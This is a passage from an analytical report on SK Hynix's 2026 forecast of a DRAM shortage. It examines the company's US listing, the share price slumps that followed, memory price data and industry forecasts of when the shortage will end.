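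Hardware sites covered the forecast from the perspective of memory buyers. TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026) had the subheading "Things will get worse before they get better" and warned that new factories were several years away. It added that if the AI bubble burst before the factories opened, memory makers could have far too much capacity, which would be bad news for them and their investors but "a welcome change for RAM buyers".

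Tom's Hardware called the outlook grim and pointed out that SK Hynix benefits financially if the shortage continues. It didn't think Kwak was merely promoting the stock, because customers had been signing supply contracts for several years ahead. But customers may have signed those contracts only as insurance, which weakens this argument.

For investors, the same forecast could be a reason to own the shares. Wealth Professional's *SK Hynix falls 15% in Seoul, cooling its Nasdaq debut rally* quoted Phil Blancato, who runs Ladenburg Thalmann Asset Management and saw strong demand into late 2027 and early 2028. The article then said Kwak "went further", as if the company's head were just a more optimistic analyst. It also quoted Morningstar's Jing Jie Yu, who disagreed and expects new capacity in 2027 and 2028 to lower prices. Gordon (2026), in *How SK Hynix just pulled off the second-largest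 U.S. share sale*, also contrasted Kwak with Yu, but quoted only Kwak's sentence about 2027. Yu was warning about oversupply in later years, so the two quotations don't contradict each other.

The most suspicious account came from the hardware site DriversCloud, where Guillaume (2026), in *SK Hynix Is Becoming Increasingly Pessimistic About DRAM*, asked whether the company might be helping to prolong a crisis from which it profits enormously. Guillaume argued that memory makers favour HBM over less profitable chips, so Kwak can easily predict a shortage that SK Hynix is helping to create. HBM does displace ordinary memory, but Nvidia and others want it, so SK Hynix would have a reason to make it even if it didn't want to keep ordinary memory scarce. It is harder to answer Guillaume's other objection, that the forecast assumes AI will keep growing and nothing guarantees that demand won't fall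 in 2028, 2029 or 2030.

Some readers suspected a sales pitch, and one commented under the Tom's Hardware story that this was "IPO 101". The timing partly undercuts that suspicion. SK Hynix had fixed the price of the new shares on 9 July, the day before the Reuters interview, so nothing Kwak said in it could raise more money. However, the general message was already familiar, because Chey had spoken in March of a shortage until 2030, long before investors placed their orders.

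SK hynix had also told investors in its prospectus to ignore press coverage and rely "only on statements made in this prospectus" when deciding whether to buy. It said the media sometimes misreported what its officers said. This is standard legal caution, but the company's chief executive gave the press a bolder forecast one day later.

### The terms of the listing and the first day

SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion by selling 177.9 million American depositary receipts (ADRs) at $149 each. ADRs trade in the United States and represent shares of a foreign company. Ten SK Hynix ADRs equal one share in Seoul. The sale increased the company's number of shares by only about 2.5%.

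Investors placed orders for nearly $200 billion of SK Hynix's American depositary receipts (ADRs), more than seven times the amount on offer, according to *SK Hynix raises US$26.5 bil in biggest foreign debut in US* by Patnaik, Lipschultz and Hughes. Some funds may have asked for more than they wanted, as memory buyers may in a shortage. The ten largest orders received nearly half of the ADRs. Three investment firms, Baillie Gifford, Coatue Management and Situational Awareness Partners, had together indicated interest in up to $7 billion, or 26% of the sale.

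The $149 price was about 3% above that day's close in Seoul, so SK Hynix didn't need to offer a discount. But the Seoul shares had been falling, and Travis Lundy, an independent analyst, told Patnaik and colleagues that $149 was below the equivalent of every other closing price in the previous few weeks.

*Memory chip giant SK Hynix jumps nearly 13% in Wall Street debut* (Troise, 2026) reported that the ADRs opened at $170 on 10 July and closed at $168.01, a gain of 12.8%. Yang and Li's figures of $168.85 and 13.3% are from that afternoon, before the close. The whole gain came at the open. Morningstar's *SK Hynix stock surges in US IPO* reported that Nick Einhorn of Renaissance Capital considered this a strong start, because a company whose shares already trade elsewhere usually sees little change on its first day.

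Every account describes this as the largest first share sale in the United States by a foreign company, but they rank it differently against other sales. Renaissance Capital put it second among all initial public offerings, behind SpaceX in June. SiliconANGLE (2026) also ranked it second in the world, ahead of the $25.6 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. Bloomberg's data put it third, probably because they include the extra shares that Aramco's underwriters sold after the offering, which took Aramco's total above SK Hynix's.

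Sources also differ on the size of the previous foreign record, the Chinese company Alibaba's 2014 offering. Morningstar put it at $21 billion, while Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised SK Hynix's underwriters, put it at $25 billion. Extra shares again probably explain the difference, and SK Hynix raised more than either figure.

Memory shares had peaked in June, but Financial News (2026) reported that Dan Coatsworth, head of investment at the British broker AJ Bell, took the first day as a sign that they were pausing and had not yet peaked.

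### The fall in July

SK Hynix's Seoul shares had lost 18% in the two weeks before the New York listing, as investors doubted that the rally in AI shares could last. The company's shares were still worth more than seven times their price a year earlier. They fell 15.4% on Monday 13 July, the first day of trading in Seoul after the listing and the Reuters interview.

Bloomberg and the data company LSEG counted this as the largest one-day fall in the company's history, while Reuters' *SK Hynix plunges after Nasdaq debut as memory chip euphoria cools* (2026) called it the largest in nearly two decades. The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, fell 9%, and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. SK Hynix and Samsung then made up more than half of the index, so their falls accounted for much of the drop.

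Traders had several explanations for the plunge in SK Hynix's shares. Many investors were taking profits now that the listing was over. Others were moving from the Seoul shares into the new ADRs, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SK Hynix Shares Plunge Most on Record in Deepening Korea Selloff*. In a report that was also circulating, the broker Korea Investment & Securities predicted that SK Hynix's second-quarter operating profit would be 8% below the consensus because HBM prices were rising more slowly than those of ordinary memory. President Lee Jae Myung said that day that the government would help speed up the new fabs, which added to fears of a glut.

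By early trading in New York on 13 July, SK Hynix's ADRs stood at $154.70, 3.8% above the offer price, while its Seoul shares had lost about 16% since the offer. The ADRs cost 25.6% more than the Seoul shares, although both represent the same company. The ADRs of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, trade at 13% to 14% above its Taipei shares, according to Daniel Yoo of Yuanta Securities. He told CNBC that everybody was confused about the fair price.

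Traders would normally close such a gap by buying shares in Seoul, exchanging them for ADRs and selling those in New York. But SK hynix warned in its prospectus that this exchange may need its consent, which it might not give. Without that trade the gap can last, and a fund that switches from Seoul shares to ADRs widens it. The company also warned that attempts to profit from price differences could cause "unexpected volatility" in both markets.

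Borrowed money made the fall worse. Some funds aim to deliver twice the daily return of SK Hynix's shares. Suppose investors have $100 in one of these funds, so it needs exposure to $200 of shares. When the shares fall 15.4%, the $200 becomes $169.20 and the investors are left with $69.20. The fund then needs only $138.40 of exposure, so its managers have to sell $30.80 of shares, regardless of their view of the memory market.

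One such fund in Hong Kong, run by CSOP, had grown to more than $17 billion, Gordon reported. It lost over a third of its value on 13 July. South Korea had allowed similar funds in April, but only Samsung and SK Hynix qualified under its strict rules, which pushed small investors into those two stocks. Lee Chan-jin, the governor of the Financial Supervisory Service, said in June that he wished he had lain down in protest to stop the funds.

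On 28 July the KOSPI fell more than 8% during the day and trading stopped again. Financial News' *SK hynix's Market Cap Halved in a Month* (2026) put the drop in SK Hynix's share price since the June peak at about 45%, slightly less than its headline suggested. Investors feared that customers would buy less if memory became too expensive, and that Samsung and SK Hynix would build too much. Higher interest rates and forced sales by investors who had borrowed made the drop steeper. In Tokyo, shares in the NAND maker Kioxia fell more than 18% during the day.

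### From the August recovery to December

SK Hynix reported record second-quarter earnings on 29 July, and its shares rose almost 4% in early trading, according to Kim (2026) in *Rebound on Record Earnings… SK hynix Rises Over 3%*. By 10 August the shares had fallen to about 1.42 million won, roughly half their June peak, but they then gained 12% in three days.

Financial News' *How much will Samsung Electronics and SK hynix rise?* (2026) attributed this recovery to foreign buyers, low valuations, long-term supply contracts and hopes of larger payments to shareholders. Foreign investors bought a net 1.2 trillion won of SK Hynix shares that week, after selling 3.5 trillion won the week before. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, which had warned of a correction in July, now recommended buying again because the shares had fallen further than it expected. It was no more confident about memory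 than before, and still thought that price rises might slow from the fourth quarter.

On 19 August SK Hynix announced its 40 trillion won buyback, and the KOSPI rose the next morning, Money Today reported. A buyback can raise the share price even if the outlook for memory hasn't changed, because each remaining share gets a larger part of the profits. Even so, the broker Hana Securities, cited by Kim (2026), said Korean memory companies were recovering more weakly than their foreign rivals.

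SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on 28 October, when the company reported record third-quarter results and forecast a shortage through 2030. They were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak, Ganglani reported. Investors feared that AI spending would slow because of delays in building data centres and doubts about the returns. On 27 October, the Bank of Korea estimated that the country's exports could fall up to $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if American technology companies cut their infrastructure spending.

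Shares fell again after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American midterm elections, because investors feared stricter rules for AI data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wanted to suspend approvals for new data centres because of the water and electricity they use. According to Park (2026), in *Black Friday*, the KOSPI fell 5.28% on 5 November and 6.02% on 6 November, when SK Hynix fell 10.44%. SK Hynix and Samsung were then worth less than half their combined value on 25 June.

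Doubts about AI profits then spread across Asia. Lee (2026) reported in *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low as AI worries spark Asia-wide tech* that on 20 November the KOSPI fell 5.21% to its lowest close since January, while Taiwan's main index lost 6.23% and Japan's 4.74%. On 25 November the KOSPI lost 6.16% and SK Hynix dropped another 11.05%, to 1.03 million won. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares retreat over 6% on revived AI uncertainties* (2026) attributed the retreat to an overnight fall in American technology shares and worries about new US tariffs.

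Six trading days later, on 3 December, the shares had recovered by 30% to 1,337,000 won. *SK Hynix-Aktie +3,6%* (2026) linked that day's gain to South Korea's chip exports, which reached a record $62.98 billion in November, more than half of the country's exports. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares rise for 6th day to 1-month high on tech rally* (2026) pointed to foreign buying. Lee's *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (2026) reported that investors also hoped the government would use a fund to support share prices.

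The market lost much of that week's gain in a single day, as 강 (2026) reported in *6일간 달리더니 하루 만에 '와르르'…코스피 뒤흔든 오픈AI의 경고*. On 4 December, the Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI was nearly 20% short of its internal revenue target for the fourth quarter. SK Hynix fell more than 6% and the KOSPI fell 5.01%, according to Park (2026) in *KOSPI's 7-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns*. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, hardly higher than it had been two months earlier, while the company planned to spend about $750 billion on computing power through 2030.

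The OpenAI report is more directly relevant to Kwak's forecast than the other news behind these moves. If OpenAI can't pay for the data centres it has planned, demand for memory near the end of the decade will be lower. The effect on 2027 would be smaller, since SK Hynix has already sold more than half of that year's capacity under long-term agreements.

| Date (2026) | Close in Seoul (won) | Change since 9 July | Source |
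|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 2,186,000 | | SK hynix |
| 13 July | about 1,840,000 | −16% | Calculated from Wealth Professional and Troise |
| 28 July | 1,550,000 | −29% | Calculated from Kim |
| 10 August | about 1,420,000 | −35% | Calculated from Financial News |
| 13 August | 1,593,000 | −27% | Financial News |
| 25 November | 1,030,000 | −53% | The Korea Herald |
| 3 December | 1,337,000 | −39% | *SK Hynix-Aktie +3,6%* |
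| 4 December | 1,250,000 | −43% | Park |

### Why the shares can fall while memory is scarce

Nobody can separate the effect of Kwak's July interview from everything else that was happening on the only days when it was fresh news. The ADRs had just begun trading, investors were switching between New York and Seoul, and funds were being forced to sell. The table is therefore not good evidence that investors disbelieved him. The interview's effect was probably small anyway, because the 2030 date was already known.

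The reaction on 28 October is also hard to interpret. SK Hynix published its forecast of a shortage through 2030 together with record profits, so either could have lifted its shares. Samsung's shares rose 9% the same day, though it reported no results, and Asian technology shares had been rising since the day before, when Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, filed for its stock market listing.

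A share price is a poor measure of a shortage because it also depends on profits for many years after the shortage ends. Suppose investors value a share by adding up ten years of profits per share. If they expect 100 won a year during a three-year shortage and 40 won a year for the next seven years, the share is worth 580 won. If they then lower their forecast for those seven years to 10 won a year, the share is worth 370 won, or 36% less, even though they expect the same shortage as before.

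Goldman Sachs took a similar position in November, sharply cutting its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix while judging that 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to 第一财经's *韩国KOSPI指数跌幅扩大至4%* (2026). A severe shortage can make investors more worried about later profits, because high prices encourage every maker to add capacity.

The share price relative to profits gives a better hint of what investors expect than daily price moves do. In mid-August, SK Hynix's shares cost only 3.2 times the profits that KB Securities expected for 2027. If profits stayed at that level from 2027 on, the company would earn its entire market value before the end of 2030. Investors confident of that would probably have paid much more for the shares.

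The low price therefore suggests that many investors expected profits to fall well before then, or thought KB's estimate was too high. But Korean shares have long been cheaper than similar foreign ones, so the price doesn't prove either. Gordon wrote that analysts usually blame the way the country's family-controlled conglomerates treat other shareholders. Profits could also fall while memory was still scarce, for example if new fabs raised SK Hynix's costs or customers negotiated lower prices.

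## Has the shortage deepened since July 2026?

DRAM became scarcer and more expensive between July and early December 2026, but its price rose far more slowly than in the first half of the year. The NAND shortage was easing by November. These trends cannot prove Kwak right or wrong about 2027.

### What large buyers pay

The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 13% in four months, from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, according to 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported that the same chip cost $8.70 in October 2025, so its price rose by about 20% a month until July and by about 3% a month afterwards. Each chip stores two gigabytes, so the eight chips needed for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory cost about $70 in October 2025 and $408 in November 2026.

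TrendForce compares each quarter's contract prices with those of the quarter before. Before this shortage, the largest quarterly rises in DRAM prices were around 35%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. The rows below cover different products, so only the general direction is reliable.

| Quarter | Rise from the previous quarter | What the figure covers |
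|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53% to 58% | DRAM contracts |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over 60% | DRAM contracts (forecast) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | At least 70% to 75% | LPDDR4X, an older phone memory (estimate) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 20% | Revenue per bit for all DRAM (calculated below) |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10% to 15% | Ordinary DRAM contracts (forecast) |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5% to 10% | Ordinary DRAM (forecast) |
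| Second quarter of 2027 | 3% to 8% | Ordinary DRAM (forecast) |

The LPDDR4X figure comes from TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26* (2026), and the two figures for 2027 come from EconoTimes. Even a rise of 10% to 15% a quarter is fast, since it would compound to between 46% and 75% over a year.

박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* that TrendForce gives two reasons for the fourth-quarter slowdown. Long-term agreements now cap prices on about half of the volume that customers buy, and computer and phone makers can hardly afford further increases.

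The contract price ceilings slow the rise in the average price without making memory easier to get. Suppose half of all memory is already at its ceiling price and the average price rises by 12.5%. The price of the other half must then have risen by 25%. If capped prices can still rise somewhat, the difference is smaller, but buyers without a contract still face steeper increases than the average.

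### What everyone else pays

Spot prices were falling by November. 서 (2026) reported in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* that sellers were cutting prices to clear stock, while buyers held off in case prices fell further. On 27 November the spot price of the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $60.33, down 0.7% from the previous trading day, according to 권 (2026) in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*.

That DRAM spot price is still 18% above the November contract price. Contract prices usually fall once the spot price drops below them, because large buyers can then threaten to buy elsewhere.

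Prices per gigabit make the different markets easier to compare:

| Type of price | Date (2026) | Dollars per gigabit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all DRAM sold, including HBM | Third quarter | 1.90 |
| DDR5 chip, contract | November | 3.19 |
| DDR5 chip, spot | 27 November | 3.77 |
| DDR4 chip, contract | October | 3.44 |
| DDR4 chip, spot | 27 November | 5.34 |

The average comes from Counterpoint Research, and the other rows are calculated from chip prices reported by 박, TechRadar and 권. The average is far below the published contract prices even though it includes expensive HBM, so much of the world's memory must sell for less than that, most likely to large customers who agreed their terms earlier. The published prices are a better guide to what smaller buyers pay than to what hyperscalers pay.

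DDR4 is older and slower than DDR5 but costs more per gigabit, because the three large makers have moved their lines to newer products. Taiwanese companies that still make older DRAM have gained from this. 박 reported that Nanya's DRAM revenue grew by 60% in the third quarter.

Server memory cost about $1 per gigabit at the peak of the last boom in 2018, according to Counterpoint figures that TechRadar cited. The average price for all DRAM is now nearly twice that, though this average covers more than server memory.

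### NAND is already getting cheaper

The contract price of a common 128-gigabit NAND chip fell 8%, from $30.6 in October to $28.2 in November. This was its first fall in 23 months, according to 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). But this chip is used in memory cards and USB sticks, and customers had switched to other kinds of NAND because it had become expensive and hard to find. Its fall is therefore weak evidence about the drives data centres use.

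TrendForce's forecasts are better evidence. In early October, TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to rise by 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). By late November it had lowered that forecast to 8% to 13%. It now expects prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and the decline to spread to every kind of NAND from the second quarter.

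### How much of the boom is price?

Counterpoint put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments in bits grew by only about 4%. Growth of 369% means that revenue was 4.69 times as large. If shipments were 1.04 times as large, then:

4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

Each bit would then have brought in about 4.5 times as much money as a year before.

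However, the 4% is probably growth since the previous quarter. TechRadar describes it as growth "in the quarter". *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expected the industry's DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with shipments growing only 4% in a year. If shipments grew by 25%, revenue per bit was about 3.75 times its earlier level (4.69 ÷ 1.25).

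The quarterly reading also gives a plausible result for the third quarter. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reported TrendForce's estimate that DRAM revenue rose 24.5% from the second quarter. If the number of bits rose 4%, revenue per bit rose about 20%.

Revenue per bit can also rise when customers buy more of the expensive products, even if no price changes. Suppose HBM costs five times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM, and its share of all bits rises from 10% to 12%. Revenue per bit then rises by about 6%. Replacing older HBM with HBM4, or laptop memory with large server modules, has a similar effect.

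This shift accounts for part of the increase, but probably not much. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, while DDR revenue grew by 500% and revenue from LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, grew by almost 400%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The same DDR5 chip cost 5.5 times as much in September 2026 as eleven months earlier. Most of the boom therefore comes from higher prices for ordinary memory.

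South Korea's exports are an imperfect measure of scarcity for the same reason, since the government counts them in dollars. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) reported record chip exports of $62.98 billion for November, 264.9% more than a year before. That was 4% above the previous record, set in September. The contract price of the DDR5 chip rose by 6% between September and November, so higher prices alone could explain the new record. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record* reported that the trade ministry also cited higher prices, along with demand for HBM and data-centre storage.

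### What SK Hynix's profits show

SK Hynix's revenue rose from 79.3 trillion won in the second quarter to 104.6 trillion in the third, and its operating profit rose from 60.5 trillion to 83.3 trillion. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, rose from 76% to 80%.

Revenue grew by 25.3 trillion won, and 90% of that became operating profit. Costs would have risen much more if the growth had come mainly from making more chips. SK Hynix had expected its DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by about 10%. TrendForce estimated that the company's DRAM revenue rose by 43%, which implies that revenue per bit rose by about 30%. 박 reported that SK Hynix's price rise was the steepest among the three large makers and came from North American cloud companies.

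SK Hynix makes far more money from ordinary DRAM than from HBM, the product it is best known for. Ansari and Kyal reported that HBM brought in 9.4 trillion won in the second quarter, or 12% of revenue, while other DRAM brought in 48.9 trillion, or 62%. Net income that quarter was 93.9 trillion won, more than the company's revenue, because of gains outside its normal business. It therefore doesn't show how the memory market is doing.

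An 80% margin means customers pay about five times what it costs SK Hynix to make and sell the chips. They would be unlikely to pay that much if they could easily get the same memory elsewhere, so the margin is good evidence that memory is scarce. But it doesn't show how many orders go unfilled, and makers can also earn high margins by producing too little.

Margins are also a poor guide to whether a shortage is getting worse. A chip that costs $10 to make and sells for $50 has a margin of 80%. If the price falls by a fifth, to $40, the margin is still 75%.

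### Who has memory in stock

TrendForce said in its review of the second quarter that DRAM makers' inventories were at historic lows, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

In the fourth quarter, Chinese cloud companies started cutting their orders for 2027, partly because they already held large stocks. They also couldn't get enough AI processors and were earning money from AI more slowly than they had hoped, 권 reported. At least some of the demand earlier in 2026 therefore came from stockpiling, as one would expect when buyers fear running out.

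The cancelled orders are one of the best tests of the shortage because they show how easily memory makers could replace a large customer. In November, North American cloud companies quickly bought the server DRAM that the Chinese companies gave up, according to 권. The cloud companies had also ordered extra server memory in the third quarter, after finishing talks on their long-term agreements. NAND makers couldn't replace all the lost orders, because the Chinese cuts were larger than the extra North American orders.

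The North American companies may also be building up stocks, and they have their own reasons for caution. TrendForce found that DRAM buying slowed slightly from early in the fourth quarter as companies reviewed their plans for 2027 and 2028. They worried that American policy might delay data centres and that Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

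### Who goes without

When memory is scarce, its price rises until some buyers buy less or stop buying. The first to stop are usually those for whom memory is a large share of a product's cost. Suppose a $100 phone contains $15 of memory and a $30,000 car contains $100 of it. If memory becomes four times as expensive, the phone costs $45 more to make, or 45% of its price, and the car costs $300 more, or 1%.

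Forecasts for phones have fallen again and again. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Demand destruction is now measurable*, a report written by the AI model Claude, lists IDC's successive forecasts for smartphone shipments in 2026:

| Date of IDC's forecast | Expected change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% |
| February 2026 | −12.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% |

An AI-written compilation is a weak source, but TrendForce separately made a similar forecast. TrendForce expects smartphone production to fall by 15% to 20% in 2026 and more slowly in 2027, according to Circuits Assembly's *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease in Second Half of 2027*. Hetzscholdt reported that Nabila Popal of IDC thinks phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, will be "permanently uneconomical".

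Phone and PC shipments both fell by about 20% in the third quarter, according to TechRadar, and TrendForce expects notebook shipments to decline in 2027 for the second year running. Even Samsung's phone business lost money in the quarter, while the company as a whole made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, nearly all of it from chips.

Game console makers are also finding it harder to avoid raising prices, Ganglani reported. There is less sign of damage to the car industry. South Korea's car exports fell 2.8% in November, too small a change to attribute to the memory shortage.

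Smaller data-centre companies need the same server memory as the hyperscalers, but those without long-term agreements pay more for it, and many depend on borrowed money. Some may get less memory because they can't finance it, even when it is available. Kim Yong-kwan, head of strategy for Samsung's chip division, said in November that specialised AI cloud companies make up only about 8% of the market, 권 reported. Financing problems at these companies would therefore reduce total demand only a little.

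### How lost sales can ease a shortage

Suppose phones, computers and other devices use 40% of the world's DRAM. If their makers sell 20% fewer devices, they free 8% of the total supply. If they also put 10% less memory in each device, the total freed rises to 11%. TrendForce put the 2026 DRAM shortfall at 1% to 2%, so a slump in device sales could close a gap of that size within a year, even without new fabs.

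If servers need more memory, their owners soon buy what device makers give up. If servers use the other 60% of supply and their owners want 30% more, they need an extra 18% of total supply, well over what the device makers gave up. This is roughly what happened in 2026, when device sales fell sharply and DRAM prices still rose.

TrendForce's estimate of the shortfall probably leaves out people who keep an old phone because new ones are too expensive, so the shortage could look milder in 2027 than in 2026 only because more people had given up on buying a new phone. If prices fell, some of them would buy again, which would slow the fall in prices.

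Some Chinese companies are putting off purchases because DRAM is too expensive, according to 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), which cited the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The article also reported that DRAM prices had reached a record for the tenth month in a row, so these delays had not yet brought prices down.

### Are price rises speeding up or slowing down?

DRAM price rises are slowing, and TrendForce became more cautious during November. On 6 November it expected the rises to gain momentum in the first quarter of 2027, TechRadar reported. On 18 November it forecast a rise of only 5% to 10% for that quarter, less than in the quarter before.

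If the price of ordinary DRAM follows the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly forecast ranges, it will rise about 19% between the last quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2027. In late 2025 it rose more than 50% in three months.

But TrendForce has underestimated this shortage before. Early in 2026, it thought 2026 DRAM revenue could reach $404.3 billion, and DRAM makers passed that figure in the first three quarters. In May, TrendForce forecast revenue of $903.3 billion for 2027. Its November forecast of $1.15 trillion is 27% higher, even after a recent cut.

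If price rises sped up again in early 2027, it would most likely be because demand from servers was growing faster than demand from device makers was falling. That would strongly support Kwak's forecast, because prices are already so high that many buyers have left the market.

A continued slowdown would be harder to interpret. Prices could level off because supply was catching up, in which case spot prices would probably drop below contract prices and suppliers would stop finding new buyers for cancelled orders. Prices could also level off because contract ceilings held them down and phone makers had nothing more to give up. Spot prices would then stay above contract prices, and small buyers would still struggle to get memory at all. The DRAM market in early December looked more like the second case, although falling spot prices were a first sign that supply was catching up.

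## Which forecasters agree, and which expect the shortage to end sooner?

Most forecasters agree with Kwak that DRAM will be very scarce in 2027, but they disagree about 2028 and later. Memory makers expect the shortage to continue, while Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and TrendForce think supply could largely catch up with demand in 2028.

Goldman's forecast for 2027 is the closest to Kwak's. *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh* (Park, 2026) says that Goldman, in a report of 22 November, forecast DRAM supply 5.1% below demand in 2027. Goldman's description of supply as the "tightest in fifteen years" is a weaker claim than Kwak's "worst year in the industry's history", but those fifteen years include the booms of 2017–2018 and 2021.

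KB Securities expects DRAM demand to grow by 25% in 2027 and supply by only 18% (Choi, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook*). If supply was 1.5% short in 2026, in line with TrendForce's estimate, those growth rates would leave it 7% short in 2027. In July, UBS was even more pessimistic, forecasting a gap of 17 percentage points between demand and supply through 2027 (Zafar, 2026, *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply*).

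Sigmaintell disagrees most clearly, as it expects the gap to narrow in 2027. EconoTimes reported that Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of that year. Memory would still be very expensive if prices stabilised at today's level.

### How long each forecaster expects the shortage to last

Micron's forecasts have become more specific since the summer. On 1 October it expected memory supply to tighten through 2028 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). In late November Kota Nosaka, president of Micron's Japanese memory business, repeated that supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 and said customers were getting about half the DRAM they asked for (EconoTimes, 2026, *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*). Micron's figure is a share of what customers requested, so it isn't comparable with Goldman's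 5.1%.

Samsung's forecast has become vaguer and now points to a longer shortage. In August it warned that the shortage could last until 2028 (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*). By the end of October it expected shortages to persist "for years", Wang reported.

Yang and Li reported that UBS expected DRAM to be undersupplied until "at least" the second quarter of 2028. This is the earliest end the bank foresaw, rather than its best guess.

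On 27 November TrendForce published a base case and a pessimistic case for DRAM contract prices. In the base case, prices of ordinary DRAM level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to 第一财经. TrendForce expects the decline to start in the first quarter and affect every DRAM product. In *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, Morales (2026) contrasts this forecast with the makers' much later dates for the shortage to ease.

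Lorraine Tan, a director at Morningstar, said in a Reuters report carried by The Standard that the firm's base case in July was a return to the normal memory cycle. By 28 October, Morningstar's *SK hynix Inc Analysis* had a headline about "deepening undersupply" supporting near-term profits. These views are compatible because a normal cycle includes severe shortages.

| Forecaster | Latest forecast (2026) | When the shortage ends or eases | Interest |
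|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | October | Not before the end of 2030 | Sells memory |
| Micron | November | No visible end; tighter in 2027 and 2028 | Sells memory |
| Samsung | October | Not for years (in August: possibly 2028) | Sells memory, but its phone business buys it |
| Nvidia (Jensen Huang) | June | Not for several years | Buys HBM and sells AI processors |
| UBS | July | Second quarter of 2028 at the earliest | Investment bank, not an underwriter of the SK Hynix listing |
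| Goldman Sachs | November | Nearly over in 2028 | Helped lead the SK Hynix listing |
| Morgan Stanley (Shawn Kim) | November | Supply catching up around 2028 | Investment bank left out of the listing |
| TrendForce | November | Prices fall from early 2028 | Sells market research |
| Morningstar | October | No date; expects a normal cycle | Sells investment research |
| Sigmaintell | September | Gap narrows in 2027 | Consultancy |

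The companies that sell memory chips expect the shortage to end latest. Self-interest could explain this, but so could their knowledge of customers' orders. Goldman's forecast for 2028 deserves some extra weight because the bank earned fees from SK Hynix and had a commercial reason to give the company a more favorable one.

Falling prices don't necessarily mean the shortage is over. Goldman expects DRAM supply to be 1.2% short in 2028 but expects ordinary DRAM to become about a fifth cheaper. Both can happen because buyers bid much less aggressively when 1% of them will go without than when 5% will. Kwak could therefore be right that demand will still exceed supply in 2028, even if memory prices have dropped.

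张 (2026), in *强劲的2027、审慎的2028*, reported that Goldman expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 32% in 2027 and fall 19% in 2028. DRAM that cost $100 in 2026 would cost $132 in 2027 and $107 in 2028, while NAND would go from $100 to $120 and then to $95. A phone maker that waited until 2028 would still pay more for DRAM than in 2026, but less for NAND.

Morgan Stanley's assumptions for later years conflict most sharply with Kwak's forecast. On 9 November it cut its assumed average DRAM margin for 2029 to 2035 from near 60% to about 40%. For SK Hynix it now assumes 32%, close to the company's average over the past fifteen years. SK Hynix's operating margin in the third quarter was 80%, so if its costs stayed the same, a fall to 32% would mean prices about 70% lower. The average could still include high margins in 2029 and 2030 followed by some years of very low ones, but Morgan Stanley very likely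 expects memory to be less scarce than Kwak does.

Goldman cut its target price for SK Hynix shares from 3.5 million won to 2 million, and Morgan Stanley cut its target from 2.6 million to 1.6 million. Both new targets were still well above the shares' closing price of 1.03 million won on 25 November. Goldman calculated that the share price already reflected no growth in cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2028 and memory prices 40% below the bank's own forecast.

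### Will too many fabs open at once?

In July, investors started asking whether chipmakers' rush to build would end in oversupply. They feared that the memory cycle would turn from shortage to glut again, with each maker adding capacity for customers who were also waiting to buy from its rivals. Wang (2026) is headlined *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*.

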